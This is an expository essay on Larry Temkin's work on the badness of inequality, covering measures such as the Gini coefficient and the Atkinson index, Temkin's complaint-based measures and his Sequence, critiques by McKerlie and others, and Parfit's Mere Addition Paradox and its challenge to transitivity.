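# The size of welfare inequality and its badness: Temkin's Inequality and the debate it began

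## Measuring inequality before Temkin: description and evaluation

Inequality of welfare exists wherever some people are better off than others. Economists have long tried to measure how much of it there is, and moral philosophers have asked how much worse it makes a situation. In *Inequality* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin asked when one situation is worse than another regarding inequality, and looked for the answer in the complaints of people who are worse off. His colleague Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in *The size of inequality and its badness* (2003) that the size of an inequality is distinct from its badness.

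Both men inherited a technical literature on measuring inequality. Max Lorenz published his curve of cumulative shares in 1905, and Corrado Gini published his coefficient in the following decade. In 1920 Hugh Dalton proposed that economists derive measures of inequality from an explicit view of social welfare, and Anthony Atkinson did so in 1970 with the index now named after him. Most of this work concerned incomes. The philosophical debate concerns welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, and this difference affects how we can interpret the numbers.

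### Welfare levels as numbers

Philosophers write an outcome, a possible state of the world, as a list of welfare levels, so (1, 9) stands for one person at level 1 and another at level 9. In *Equality and Priority*, Derek Parfit (1997) explains that, by convention, each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be dollars, since a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit adds that the figures look more exact than they are, and he doubts that precise differences in how well off people are exist even in principle.

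Which calculations with such numbers are meaningful depends on the scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) distinguished interval scales, on which differences are meaningful, from ratio scales, on which ratios are too. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales because their zero points are arbitrary. The Celsius temperatures 20 and 10 have a ratio of two, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length has a true zero and is measured on a ratio scale, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimeters.

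In (1, 9), the difference is 8 and the ratio is 9. If we move the zero of the scale down by ten units, the same two lives are at (11, 19). The difference is still 8, but the ratio has dropped to about 1.7. So anyone who says that one person is nine times as well off as another needs a real zero of welfare, perhaps a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Measuring the difference between two people's welfare requires less, but it still takes both a common unit and a common baseline, wherever that baseline is set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a scale on which everyone's welfare has the same unit but a different constant may be added to each person's numbers. On that scale, we can compare how much two people gain from a change, but we can't say how far apart they are, because subtracting 8 from only the second person's numbers turns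 (1, 9) into (1, 1).

### Inequality as bad in itself

People object to inequality for many reasons that have to do with its effects. It can breed conflict, damage the self-respect of the worst off, and put some people in the power of others. Parfit sets these aside to isolate a further belief, which he calls the Principle of Equality: when some people are worse off than others, that is a bad thing in its own right, even if nothing bad follows from it. (He notes that one might add "through no fault or choice of theirs".)

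Parfit's test case is a Divided World, whose two halves have never heard of each other. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200; in the other, everyone is at 145. The first has the higher average. Someone who still thinks it worse cannot point to envy or domination, because the two halves have no contact, and must hold that the inequality itself is bad. Richard Norman answered that he did not know how to judge such an example without its social setting. Parfit replied that we plainly can judge it, since half at 100 and half at 200 is better than half at 100 and half at 50, and worse than everyone at 200. These comparisons give his reply little support, because in each, one outcome is better for half the people and worse for nobody, so a person with no view about equality would rank them the same way. Parfit grants that it is not obvious whether the inequality in the Divided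 World is bad.

Some egalitarians reject the principle. On the view Parfit calls deontic, unequal treatment can be unjust, but an outcome is not worse merely because some people are worse off than others. The debate between Temkin and Rabinowicz is about "telic" egalitarianism, which concerns the goodness of outcomes.

Hardly any telic egalitarian thinks equality is the only thing that counts, so the phrase "regarding inequality" matters. Parfit compares everyone at 150 with two alternatives, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Regarding inequality, everyone at 150 is the best of the three. All things considered, most people who value both equality and welfare would rank it below the first alternative, where everyone gains a lot and the inequality is trivial, and above the second.

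This separation invites the levelling-down objection. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, gives the simplest case, comparing an outcome where one person has welfare 2 and another has 1 with an outcome where both have 1. The second outcome is more equal, but nobody in it is better off. Critics find it absurd to call it better in any respect. Temkin, whom Gustafsson quotes, accepts this implication even when comparing a world where everyone is blind with one where only some people are. He denies that it gives us a reason to blind anybody, because equality "is not all that matters."

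### Transitivity

A relation such as "better than" is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not. We can ask whether "better all things considered" is transitive and, separately, whether "better regarding inequality" is.

Reasonable-looking principles can together produce a cyclical ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in which two people, Lewd and Prude, care about who reads a scandalous novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then for Lewd to read it. Suppose that society lets each man decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and that it also respects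 unanimous preferences. Under the first principle, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. Under the second, Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it, because both men prefer that, and this completes the cycle.

Any index that gives each outcome a single score ranks outcomes transitively, because "greater than" is transitive among numbers. Anyone who adopts such an index for inequality therefore accepts that "more unequal than" is transitive, even if they didn't intend to.

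### The Gini coefficient

The most familiar index of this kind uses the gaps between people. Bowles and Carlin (2023), in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality*, give the standard definition. Take every ordered pair of people, including each person paired with himself, add up the absolute differences between their levels, and divide by 2n²μ, where n is the number of people and μ is their mean level:

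G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

For (1, 9) there are four ordered pairs, with gaps 0, 8, 8 and 0, which add up to 16. The mean is 5, so the divisor is 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, and the Gini coefficient is 0.4. Since there are n² ordered pairs, dividing by n² turns the sum of the gaps into their average, and dividing by the mean makes that average relative to how well off people are overall. Dividing by the mean requires a true zero. If the zero point is moved so that (1, 9) becomes (11, 19), the coefficient falls to about 0.13, although nobody's life has changed. Income has an obvious zero but welfare may not, so putting welfare numbers into an economist's index is not enough to make it an index of welfare inequality.

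When one of two people owns everything, the standard formula for the Gini coefficient gives 0.5, although textbooks often say that the coefficient reaches 1 when one person has everything. Students at University College London noticed the discrepancy in small exercises, and Bowles and Carlin confirmed that they were right. The formula gives the lower figure because it pairs each person with himself as well as with others, and these self-pairs always contribute zero. Gini's own 1914 version left them out, and it gives 0.8 for the distribution (1, 9).

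The standard coefficient can also be described geometrically. The Lorenz curve plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on, and the coefficient is twice the area between that curve and the straight line of perfect equality. If one distribution's curve lies above another's at some point and never below it, it seems safe to call the first less unequal. Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, points out that this relation is transitive but incomplete, since it does not rank distributions whose curves cross.

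Lorenz curves do cross in practice. In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* (1973), Sen compared two estimates of the distribution of consumption in rural India in 1964–65. The poorest tenth had 3.77 percent of the total in the National Council of Applied Economic Research's figures and 3.48 percent in the National Sample Survey's. The Council's distribution was therefore better by the share of the poorest tenth, but worse by the Gini coefficient, which was 0.32 against the Survey's 0.29.

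### The Atkinson index

Atkinson's solution was to state explicitly how much one minds inequality. Louis Kaplow (2002), in *Why Measure Inequality?*, breaks the construction of Atkinson's index into four steps. The first is to choose a function that turns a distribution into a level of social welfare, and the second is to calculate that level for the actual distribution. The third is to find the "equally distributed equivalent", the level which, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare. The fourth is to divide this equivalent by the mean and subtract the result from one. The index is the fraction of the total that society could give up without reducing social welfare, as measured by the chosen function, if it shared the rest equally.

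The usual version of the function has a parameter, ε, for aversion to inequality. When ε is 0.5, the function adds up the square roots of people's levels. For (1, 9) the roots are 1 and 3, which average 2. Two people at level 4 would have the same average, so the equivalent is 4. The mean is 5, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. When ε is 1, the equivalent is the geometric mean, √(1 × 9) = 3. When ε is 2, it is the harmonic mean, 1.8.

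| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Equally distributed equivalent of (1, 9) | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

The two people stand at 1 and 9 in every row. Only the evaluator's attitude varies, and the number goes from zero to 0.64.

Changing the parameter can also reverse a ranking. The distributions (4, 10, 10) and (5, 6, 13) have the same mean of 8, and their Lorenz curves cross. At ε = 0.5 the index is about 0.038 for the first and 0.045 for the second, so the second is more unequal. At ε = 2 it is about 0.167 for the first and 0.155 for the second, so the first is more unequal, because an evaluator who is strongly averse to inequality gives most weight to the worst-off person. Kaplow describes an income change with the same structure, in which someone at the median loses two dollars while one poorer and one richer person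 gain a dollar each.

Kaplow notes that when an Atkinson index is applied to incomes, ε can express either the fact that money benefits people less the more they have, or a concern with inequality beyond that. Parfit's convention already makes every unit of welfare an equal benefit, so when the index is applied to welfare levels, ε can express only the concern with inequality, and the index is entirely a moral judgment.

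### Descriptive and normative measures

Sen distinguished descriptive from evaluative measures of inequality in 1973. He examined the rival measures and their philosophical assumptions in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), and in an article that August he discussed a theorem about Lorenz curves. If two distributions have the same total and one has a higher Lorenz curve, a series of transfers, each from a richer person to a poorer one, can turn the distribution with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve. Sen called the distribution with the higher curve more equal in a "strictly descriptive (rather than normative) sense". That such transfers also raise social welfare is a separate claim, which holds only for welfare functions that respond favorably to them.

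His later criticism of Atkinson, which Subramanian reports, was that an index of inequality must measure inequality and not the loss of welfare that inequality causes. The top row of the table supports this. A person who does not mind inequality at all sets ε at zero, and Atkinson's index then gives (1, 9) an inequality of zero. But she can see that 1 and 9 are different numbers, and denies only that the difference matters.

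The Gini coefficient may not be purely descriptive. For a given total and number of people, it can be rewritten as a weighted sum in which the poorest person's level counts most and the richest person's least. For (1, 9) the weights are 2 and 1, and the result is again 0.4. Sen gave axioms under which a planner would want to minimize exactly this quantity, though he did not intend to "lay down [his] life" for them. The coefficient can therefore be based on a welfare function. Kaplow sensibly replies that such a function exists for most descriptive measures, but that it is usually neither the reason people use them nor very attractive as an ethical view.

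Kaplow's own challenge is more basic. He asks why we should measure inequality at all, and he thinks there is no good answer for a normative index. By the end of the second step the analyst has already fully assessed social welfare, and the remaining steps only remove information. For a descriptive index the answer depends on its purpose, so no measure is best "in a vacuum". A criminologist, for example, should look at the bottom of the distribution if poverty drives people to crime, but at the top if rich targets attract thieves.

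Bowles and Carlin illustrate the point in their dispute with the economist Debraj Ray, who holds that we should choose among measures by the ethical axioms they satisfy. One of his axioms is that copying a population leaves its inequality unchanged. The standard Gini coefficient satisfies this axiom, giving 0.4 for both (1, 9) and (1, 1, 9, 9). Under Gini's 1914 version, the score drops from 0.8 to about 0.53. Bowles and Carlin welcome the drop because they want to measure inequality as people experience it, and in the larger group people sometimes meet their equals.

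The first half of Kaplow's challenge has less force against a philosopher like Temkin. Kaplow starts from a finished social welfare function, which a pluralist egalitarian does not yet have. She is still working out how much the inequality in an outcome should count before weighing it against everything else. She needs to know how bad the inequality is to reach an overall judgment, so she cannot derive its badness from that judgment. The second half still applies, because anyone who speaks of the size of an inequality apart from its badness needs some account of what that size is.

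On a modest account, the size of an inequality depends only on people's welfare levels, with no parameter for how much anyone minds it. People who think inequality terrible and people who think it harmless can agree that two people at welfare levels 1 and 9 are farther apart than two at 3 and 7. Evaluation can still enter through the axioms for an index. Many economists want an index to respond more to a transfer among the poor than to an equal transfer among the rich, and Kaplow suspects that such requirements appeal to people because of ideas about social welfare. If size depends on differences, he is surely right, since 1 and 3 are as far apart as 11 and 13. But if it depends on ratios, there is a purely descriptive reason to treat the two pairs differently.

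Structural tests can rule out some indices, but they don't settle this question. *Measure of Morality* (2025) discards most indices because they stay constant under too many transformations or too few, and keeps the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index as candidates for a formal egalitarianism. Only the Atkinson index needs a parameter for aversion to inequality. Both are relative measures, so they stay the same when a distribution between two people changes from (1, 9) to (2, 18), although the difference between the two people doubles.

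## Temkin's complaints and the Sequence, 1986 to 1995

In a 1986 article and in chapters 2 and 3 of his 1993 book, both called *Inequality*, Temkin started with individual people, not with an index. He first asked which of them have something to object to, and how much. He then asked how to combine their objections into a judgment about the whole outcome.

Some judgments of this kind are easy. Temkin wrote in a 2001 summary of the book that, among equally deserving people, inequality is worse than equality and large gaps are worse than small ones. Comparing outcomes is harder when the gap stays the same and the number of people on each side changes. One person in ten might be far below the other nine, or nine might be far below the tenth. Temkin found plausible reasons for thinking the first outcome worse regarding inequality, for thinking the second worse, and for thinking that neither is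 very bad.

### What a complaint is

For Temkin, a person has a complaint if she is worse off than others through no fault or choice of her own, whether or not she minds. In a passage from the 1986 article that Cowell and Ebert (2004) quote in *Complaints and inequality*, he allows that the worst-off may never complain and that the best-off may be as concerned about inequality as anyone else. The best-off still have nothing to complain about, because nobody in their world is better off than they are.

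This is also how Temkin answers the charge that egalitarians are merely envious. Someone who condemns past inequality between clan leaders and their followers does not covet what the leaders had, and may well be much better off than they were. She objects because the inequality was unfair. For Temkin, concern about inequality is the part of our concern about fairness that deals with how people fare relative to others. If he gives Andrea one piece of candy and Rebecca two, he expects Andrea to call it unfair immediately.

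It follows that deserved inequalities, if there are any, are not bad. The book's examples avoid this complication because, as Adler (2013) notes in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Temkin assumes throughout that people are equally skilled, hardworking and morally worthy.

Adler also points out that a complaint concerns a person's position within a single outcome, so she can have one even when no alternative would help her. The third person is at level 1 in both (10, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 1). She has a complaint in the first, where two people are above her, but none in the second. On the approach Adler prefers, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, people have claims only in favor of outcomes that are better for them, so she has no claim either way.

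### Complex, individualistic and essentially comparative

Temkin contrasts his account with what he takes to be the common view, that inequality is simple, holistic and essentially distributive.

Most people who hear that Temkin works on inequality ask him which groups he means, such as women and men, or Americans and Ethiopians. He calls his view "individualistic" because he thinks that individuals, not groups, are the proper objects of moral concern, and that our judgments about an outcome generally rest on judgments about how individuals fare in it. Suppose white people are on average better off than black people. Someone who cares about inequality should still favor a transfer from a better-off black person to a worse-off white person, and oppose the reverse transfer unless it has good indirect effects in the long run.

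Temkin uses "essentially comparative" to mean that egalitarians care fundamentally about how people fare relative to each other. He contrasts this concern with John Rawls's maximin principle, which requires a society to raise the expectations of its worst-off group as far as possible. Unlike many people, Temkin does not regard this principle as egalitarian, because it concerns how well off the worst-off are, not how they compare with anyone else. It permits a vast increase in inequality for a slight gain at the bottom.

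Temkin uses almost the same phrase with a different meaning in his work on transitivity. On the Essentially Comparative View, which Temkin (2014) discusses in *Rethinking the Good*, the factors relevant to judging an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with. That view concerns comparisons between outcomes, whereas the comparisons here are between people in the same outcome. One can accept that inequality depends on comparisons between people without accepting the Essentially Comparative View. In (10, 10, 1), for example, the distances between people add up to 18 whatever the alternative. A measure can therefore depend entirely on comparisons between people and still give each outcome a fixed score, which guarantees a transitive ranking.

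The claim that inequality is complex needs more support than the other two. Temkin argues that several distinct ideas, which he calls aspects, influence our judgments of how unequal an outcome is, and that they often conflict. If he is right, ranking outcomes by how unequal they are is harder than most people assume, even once we know what we want to equalize. Nine of the aspects come from pairing each of three accounts of how large a complaint is with each of three ways of combining complaints.

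### The nine complaint measures

In an example of Adler's, three people are at levels 10, 20 and 100, and the size of the worst-off person's complaint is different on each account. Her complaint is 90 relative to the best-off person and about 33.3 relative to the average of about 43.3. Relative to all those better off, it is the sum of her distances from each of them, 10 + 90 = 100.

Each standard has some appeal. Only the best-off person has nothing to complain about, so her level is a natural benchmark for the rest. The average is what everyone would have if they shared the same total equally. Temkin's book gives an explicit argument for the third account, which Gustafsson quotes. If it is bad for you to fare worse than one other person through no fault of your own, it should be worse still to fare worse than two.

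The average is the hardest of the three to reconcile with Temkin's starting point. On Adler's reading, this account gives complaints only to people below the average. In (1, 10, 10, 11) the average is 8, so the two people at 10 have no complaint, although they are worse off than the person at 11 through no fault of their own. Cowell (2006), in *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints*, also finds it unclear what a complaint would mean for someone above the average.

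Cowell also gives a different formula for complaints against all those better off, using a person's distance from the average level of the people above her instead of the sum of her distances from each of them. On this formula, someone with one person 9 units above her has the same complaint as someone with nine people 9 units above her. This conflicts with Temkin's argument, on which the complaint must grow with the number of people who are better off.

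There are also three ways to combine complaints. The first is to add them up. The second is to give larger complaints extra weight before adding, and Adler suggests a simple way to do this: apply a convex function, such as squaring, to each complaint. The third is to attend first to the worst-off person and compare outcomes by their largest complaints. Temkin calls this last rule a maximin principle too, but it differs from Rawls's because it depends on the size of the worst-off person's complaint rather than her level of welfare. Adler mentions a variant that breaks ties by comparing the second-largest complaints, then the third-largest, and so on.

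These choices matter even in tiny populations. Suppose five units of welfare move from the middle person to the worst-off one, so that (10, 20, 100) becomes (15, 15, 100). The total of the complaints stays at 170 when they are measured against the best-off person, and at about 56.7 when they are measured against the average. Measured against all those better off, the total falls from 180 to 170, because the gap of 10 between the two poorer people has gone. The largest complaint falls under all three comparisons.

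### The Sequence for ten people

Temkin's main test case is a series of outcomes he calls the Sequence. The population and the two welfare levels are the same in every outcome. In the first outcome, one person is at the lower level and everyone else is at the higher one. In each later outcome, one more person is at the lower level, until only one is left at the higher level.

With ten people, each at a welfare level of 10 or 1, the Sequence has nine outcomes. One person is worse off in the first, five in the middle one, and nine in the last. The table gives the results of the nine measures for these three outcomes, in that order. It uses squaring as the example of extra weight.

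| How complaints combine | Against the best-off person | Against the average | Against all those better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 9, 45, 81 | 8.1, 22.5, 8.1 | 81, 225, 81 |
| Squared, then added | 81, 405, 729 | 65.6, 101.3, 7.3 | 6,561, 10,125, 729 |
| Largest complaint only | 9, 9, 9 | 8.1, 4.5, 0.9 | 81, 45, 9 |

In the right-hand column, the one worse-off person in the first outcome is 9 units below each of nine people, so her complaint is 81. In the middle outcome, five people are each 9 units below five others, so each has a complaint of 45 and the total is 225. In the last outcome, nine people are each 9 units below one person, so each has a complaint of 9 and the total is again 81.

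The measures order the Sequence in three ways. It gets worse and then better on the four measures that add complaints, squared or not, against the average or against all those better off. It gets better and better if we look only at the largest complaint against either of those standards. It gets worse and worse if we add complaints, squared or not, against the best-off person. It also gets worse and worse if we look only at the largest complaint against the best-off person. That complaint is 9 throughout, so the tie-breaking rule decides the order, and each outcome has one more complaint of 9 than the one before.

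The last two columns agree about the Sequence because it has only two levels. With ten people, each worse-off person's complaint against all those better off is ten times her complaint against the average. The two accounts disagree when there are people at levels in between, as they did for (10, 20, 100).

The result for weighted addition depends on how much extra weight larger complaints get. If we add complaints against all those better off without weighting them, inequality is worst when five people are worse off. If we square the complaints, it is worst when three people are worse off. If we raise them to the sixth power, it is worst when one person is worse off, and the Sequence gets better and better from there. Views can therefore range continuously from simple addition to counting only the largest complaint, and someone torn between two of the orderings may just be unsure how heavily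 to weight large complaints.

### Temkin's reasons for the three orderings

Temkin does not derive the orderings from formulas alone. He gives reasons for each that he expects egalitarians to feel.

One reason for "better and better" is that the inequality can seem less gratuitous as more people are worse off. When only one person in ten is worse off, sharing equally would put everyone at 9.1. Nine people would lose 0.9 each and one would gain 8.1, so the nine benefit very little from the inequality. When five are worse off, equality would take 4.5 from each of the other five, and their reluctance to share is easier to understand. When nine are worse off, equality would take 8.1 from one person and give the others 0.9 each.

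This is a weak reason for a judgment about inequality. How much the better-off would lose if we removed an inequality is relevant to whether we should remove it, and Temkin himself says of the middle case that we might not think the better-off are morally required to redistribute. Elsewhere in the same essay he insists on separating what is better regarding equality from what is better all things considered. The loss to the better-off seems to belong to the second judgment.

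His other reason for "better and better" is stronger. In the first outcome a single person bears the whole burden of the inequality, while in the last each worse-off person is as well off as everyone but one. The worst-off person's complaint against all those better off falls from 81 to 45 to 9. Temkin compares our reaction to the Sequence with our reaction to a tyrant who humiliates people. We may hope that the tyrant picks few victims, but we find it especially unfair when a small group is singled out. He suspects that this helps explain why people were slow to recognize discrimination against women, since half the population was treated the same way. But nobody in the Sequence has wronged anyone, so some of the force of the comparison may come from our objection to the tyrant's conduct.

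Temkin gives two reasons for "worse, then better". The first and last outcomes are both close to perfect equality, since nine of the ten people are at the same level, while the middle outcome is split in half. He also argues from complaints: one person has a large complaint in the first outcome, many people have fairly large complaints in the middle one, and many have tiny complaints in the last. If each person's complaint is measured against everyone better off, the complaints total 81, 225 and 81.

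The exact tie between the first and last outcomes depends on the further assumption that complaints grow in proportion to the number of people above. Temkin's argument that it is worse to be below two people than below one shows only that complaints should grow with that number. If a complaint grew with the square root of the number, the totals would be 27, about 101 and 81. The Sequence would still get worse and then better, but the last outcome would be three times as bad as the first.

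The reasoning behind "worse and worse" is simpler. The gap between the two groups stays the same while more and more people are in the worse-off group. Measured against the best-off person, the complaints add up to 9, 45 and 81. When Temkin asks audiences for the worst periods of inequality in history, one of the most common answers is medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles in luxury and a mass of struggling peasants. He finds the same idea in the Marxian account of capitalism, where more and more of the bourgeoisie sink into the proletariat.

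Both examples also involve widespread poverty. In the Sequence, total welfare falls from 91 to 55 to 19, so anyone who cares about welfare will think the outcomes get worse, even if she is indifferent to inequality. Temkin admits that factors other than equality may influence his audiences' answers. To isolate the effect of inequality, people would have to ignore how badly the peasants lived and consider only how their lives compared with the nobles', which is hard to do reliably.

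We can also assess the orderings by looking just outside the Sequence, where everyone is equal. Cowell and Ebert point out that when we measure complaints against the best-off person, inequality rises until the end of the Sequence and then falls to zero. With ten people, each at either 10 or 1, the total is 81 when nine are at 1 and zero when the tenth joins them. The worst-off person's complaint against all those better off is zero when everyone is at 10, and reaches its maximum of 81 as soon as one person drops to 1. On both measures, the most unequal outcome in the series is only one person away from perfect equality. People who are moved by the thought of a single victim will accept this at the start of the Sequence, and people who are moved by that of a single privileged person will accept it at the end. But anyone who thinks of inequality as departure from equality will find both results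 strange.

The choice between orderings has a practical implication that Temkin calls surprising and somewhat dismaying. He thinks the real world resembles the last outcome, with a few people well off and most badly off. Suppose the most we can do is raise some of the worse-off, so that five people out of ten are at the lower level instead of nine. Four people gain 9 units each and nobody loses. But if each person's complaint is measured against everyone better off, the sum of complaints rises from 81 to 225 and the largest complaint rises from 9 to 45. Equality improves only on the measures based on the best-off person. Temkin considers it almost certain that, when every plausible aspect of inequality is taken into account, the middle outcome, with five people at each level, is worse for equality than the last.

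He does not conclude that we should oppose such programs, since equality isn't all that matters, but he thinks we would have to stop defending them on grounds of equality. He also doubts that the choice is so restricted. He credits the philosopher Thomas Pogge with a calculation that half of one percent of the income of the top fifth of earners would be more than enough to double the income of everyone in the bottom fifth. A small transfer from everyone at the top to everyone at the bottom would narrow every gap between the two groups and reduce inequality on all nine measures.

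### Do conflicting intuitions show that inequality is complex?

Temkin's list extends beyond the nine complaint measures. McKerlie (1995), in a critical notice of the book titled "Larry S. Temkin Inequality", counts twelve aspects, three of which are not about individual complaints: gratuitousness, deviation from equality, and what Temkin calls social inequality. Temkin puts the number at "at least twelve". He finds some more appealing than others, but thinks each captures something in egalitarian thinking that we cannot easily dismiss. Some of them appear to rest on contrary views, so he concludes that the notion of equality is either largely inconsistent and severely limited, or complex, many-sided and partly incomplete.

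Temkin's evidence is that egalitarians feel pulled in different directions. We judge a case confidently when the aspects agree about it and hesitate when they disagree. McKerlie suggests another explanation, drawing on Temkin's own remarks. The book presents many cases as diagrams, and in some of them an increase in inequality is obvious. We may be confident about these cases simply because we can see the increase, and hesitate about others because we can't. We could hesitate for this reason even if we had only one way of thinking about equality.

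For example, someone who cares only about the sum of the gaps between people might compare the outcome in the Sequence where two people are worse off with the one where seven are. The first has sixteen unequal pairs and the second has twenty-one, so the sums are 144 and 189. She is unlikely to see this at a glance and might well hesitate, even though her view is simple.

This suggests a way to test the two explanations. If someone hesitates only because the answer is hard to see, she should stop hesitating once she has done the arithmetic. If she knows that the gaps in the first and last outcomes of the Sequence both add up to 81, and still feels that it is worse for one person to be below nine others, some other idea must be influencing her. McKerlie's suggestion therefore weakens the argument from hesitation, but it has less force against Temkin's reasons for the three orderings, which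 many readers will find persuasive even after the arithmetic is clear. In *Measuring inequality by counting 'complaints'*, Devooght (2002) used student questionnaires to study how many people share these intuitions.

McKerlie also notices that the complaint measures that depart from "worse, then better" all use either the maximin principle or the best-off person as the standard, and that the same two ideas account for the divergent measures in several of the book's other cases. Without them, only four of the nine measures would be left, and these all give the Sequence the same shape, provided that the extra weight for large complaints is moderate. A critic who wanted to show that inequality is simpler than Temkin thinks could therefore remove most of the conflict with two good arguments, one against each idea, instead of refuting eight measures one by one.

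Temkin himself nearly gives the first of these arguments. In the passage Gustafsson quotes, he defends adding complaints on the ground that more of what is bad is worse than less of it, so if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it should be even worse for two people to be. If he is right, an outcome should not be judged only by its largest complaint, because any number of other people could then have equally large complaints without making the outcome worse. The tie-breaking rule avoids this result, but it still ranks one complaint of 81 as worse than any number of complaints of 80. Temkin presents the passage as expressing "the ultimate intuition underlying egalitarianism", which is hard to reconcile with treating the maximin aspects as equally fundamental.

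McKerlie's other suggestion, about the measure this passage supports, is that we could regard the sum of all the inequalities between individuals simply as the distance between an outcome and equality. In the middle outcome of the Sequence, twenty-five pairs of people are at different levels, each 9 units apart, so the total is 225. We can calculate this without asking who has a complaint or deciding which equal distribution to measure the distance from, whereas adding complaints against the average requires us to treat the average as the standard. On this reading, adding complaints against all those better off and measuring deviation from equality are no longer separate aspects.

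Dividing the sum by the square of the number of people gives a measure familiar to economists, which Cowell calls the absolute Gini coefficient. It is 0.81, 2.25 and 0.81 for the three outcomes. The standard coefficient also divides by the average level, which changes the order. It is about 0.09 for the first outcome, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.43 for the last, because the same gaps are larger relative to a lower average. Over the full Sequence the standard coefficient still rises and then falls, but it peaks when eight people are worse off instead of five.

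If the sum is only a distance, it gives no special support to the claim that inequality is individualistic. We can assign each gap to the worse-off person, as Temkin does, and call the total of her gaps her complaint. We can equally well assign each gap to the pair, so that the inequality belongs to the relation between two people and not to either of them. The sum is the same either way. McKerlie suspects that the individualistic view omits something important, and compares it to negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that only suffering counts. In the first outcome of the Sequence, thirty-six of the forty-five pairs are equal, but on Temkin's account this equality has no positive value that could offset the one person's complaint. McKerlie considers repairing the view either by adding an aspect of equality that doesn't reduce to individuals or by counting equality between people as good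 in itself. Rabinowicz later objected, in *The size of inequality and its badness*, that complaints are out of place if the badness of inequality is impersonal, as Temkin believes.

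## Temkin's argument from equality against transitivity, 1987 to 1999

Every outcome in the Sequence contains the same ten people, and only their welfare levels vary. A year after his first article on complaints, Temkin turned to outcomes with different numbers of people. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), he examined a puzzle of Derek Parfit's and argued that, on Parfit's assumptions, "a radical conclusion seems to follow": "better than" is not transitive, even when it means "better all things considered". He restated the argument in 1997 in "Rethinking the Good", his essay for the collection *Reading Parfit*.

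### The Mere Addition Paradox

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes he calls A, A+ and B. The numbers below are illustrative, and each could stand for a billion people at that level of welfare.

| Outcome | Welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | 20 | 10 |
| A+ | (10, 10, 4, 4) | 28 | 7 |
| B | (8, 8, 8, 8) | 32 | 8 |

Suppose that the two people in A also exist in A+ and B, and that everyone has a life well worth living. Parfit pictures A+ as the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and A as a world in which nobody lives in the Americas. The extra people in A+ therefore affect nobody else, and are not worse off because of social injustice, and Parfit calls adding them "mere addition".

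He thinks most of us would judge that A is better than B. B contains more welfare in total, but everyone in it is worse off than everyone in A. Anyone who thinks that the larger total makes B better faces the same choice between B and an outcome C, which has twice as many people as B, all of them worse off than the people in B. After enough steps, this reasoning implies that the best outcome is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion.

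We would also judge that B is better than A+. Two people are 2 units worse off in B, but the other two are 4 units better off, and everyone is equally well off. B is therefore better in both equality and the sum of benefits. Parfit argues that the ocean between the groups makes no difference. If you alone could reach two people in separate societies, and could either keep the richer one at his level or raise the poorer one by more than the richer would lose, most people would want you to help the poorer one. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, mentions a consideration in favor of A+. Nobody in B is as well off as the best-off people in A+, so some of the best things in life may be missing from B. To rank A+ above B for this reason, we would have to care more about a loss to the best-off than about a larger gain to people below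 them.

Finally, A+ does not seem worse than A. The two original people are just as well off, and the others have good lives. Average welfare is lower, but Parfit finds it absurd to think this matters. If it did, evidence that the ancient Egyptians lived very well would make it more likely that having a child today is bad, because the child would be more likely to lower the average across all lives ever lived.

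### How the judgments conflict

If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+. This contradicts our judgment that A+ is not worse than A. Anyone who accepts all three judgments must therefore withdraw one or give up transitivity. Parfit assumes that "worse than" is transitive, so he must reject one of the judgments.

The judgments don't form a cycle like the one about Lewd and Prude, because a cycle would require A+ to be better than A, and Parfit claims only that it is not worse. He doesn't think that mere addition makes an outcome better, so no other outcome is better than A.

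Even without a cycle, the failure of transitivity affects how we choose. We often choose, as in Temkin's example of buying a car, by comparing options two at a time and discarding the worse one. Temkin points out that this method depends on transitivity. If we start with A and B, we discard B, then compare A with A+ and discard neither. If we start with B and A+, we discard A+, then compare A with B and discard B. Whether we discard A+ therefore depends on the order of the comparisons.

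A small change to the example does produce a cycle. Suppose that trade with the extra people raises the original two to 11, so that A+ becomes (11, 11, 4, 4). This is better for both people in A, and it is hard to deny that the outcome is better. B still seems better than the new A+, since it has a higher total, 32 against 30, and no inequality. If A is better than B, each of the three outcomes is now worse than another. Handfield observes in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that it is unclear how judgments about what is better could then guide a choice.

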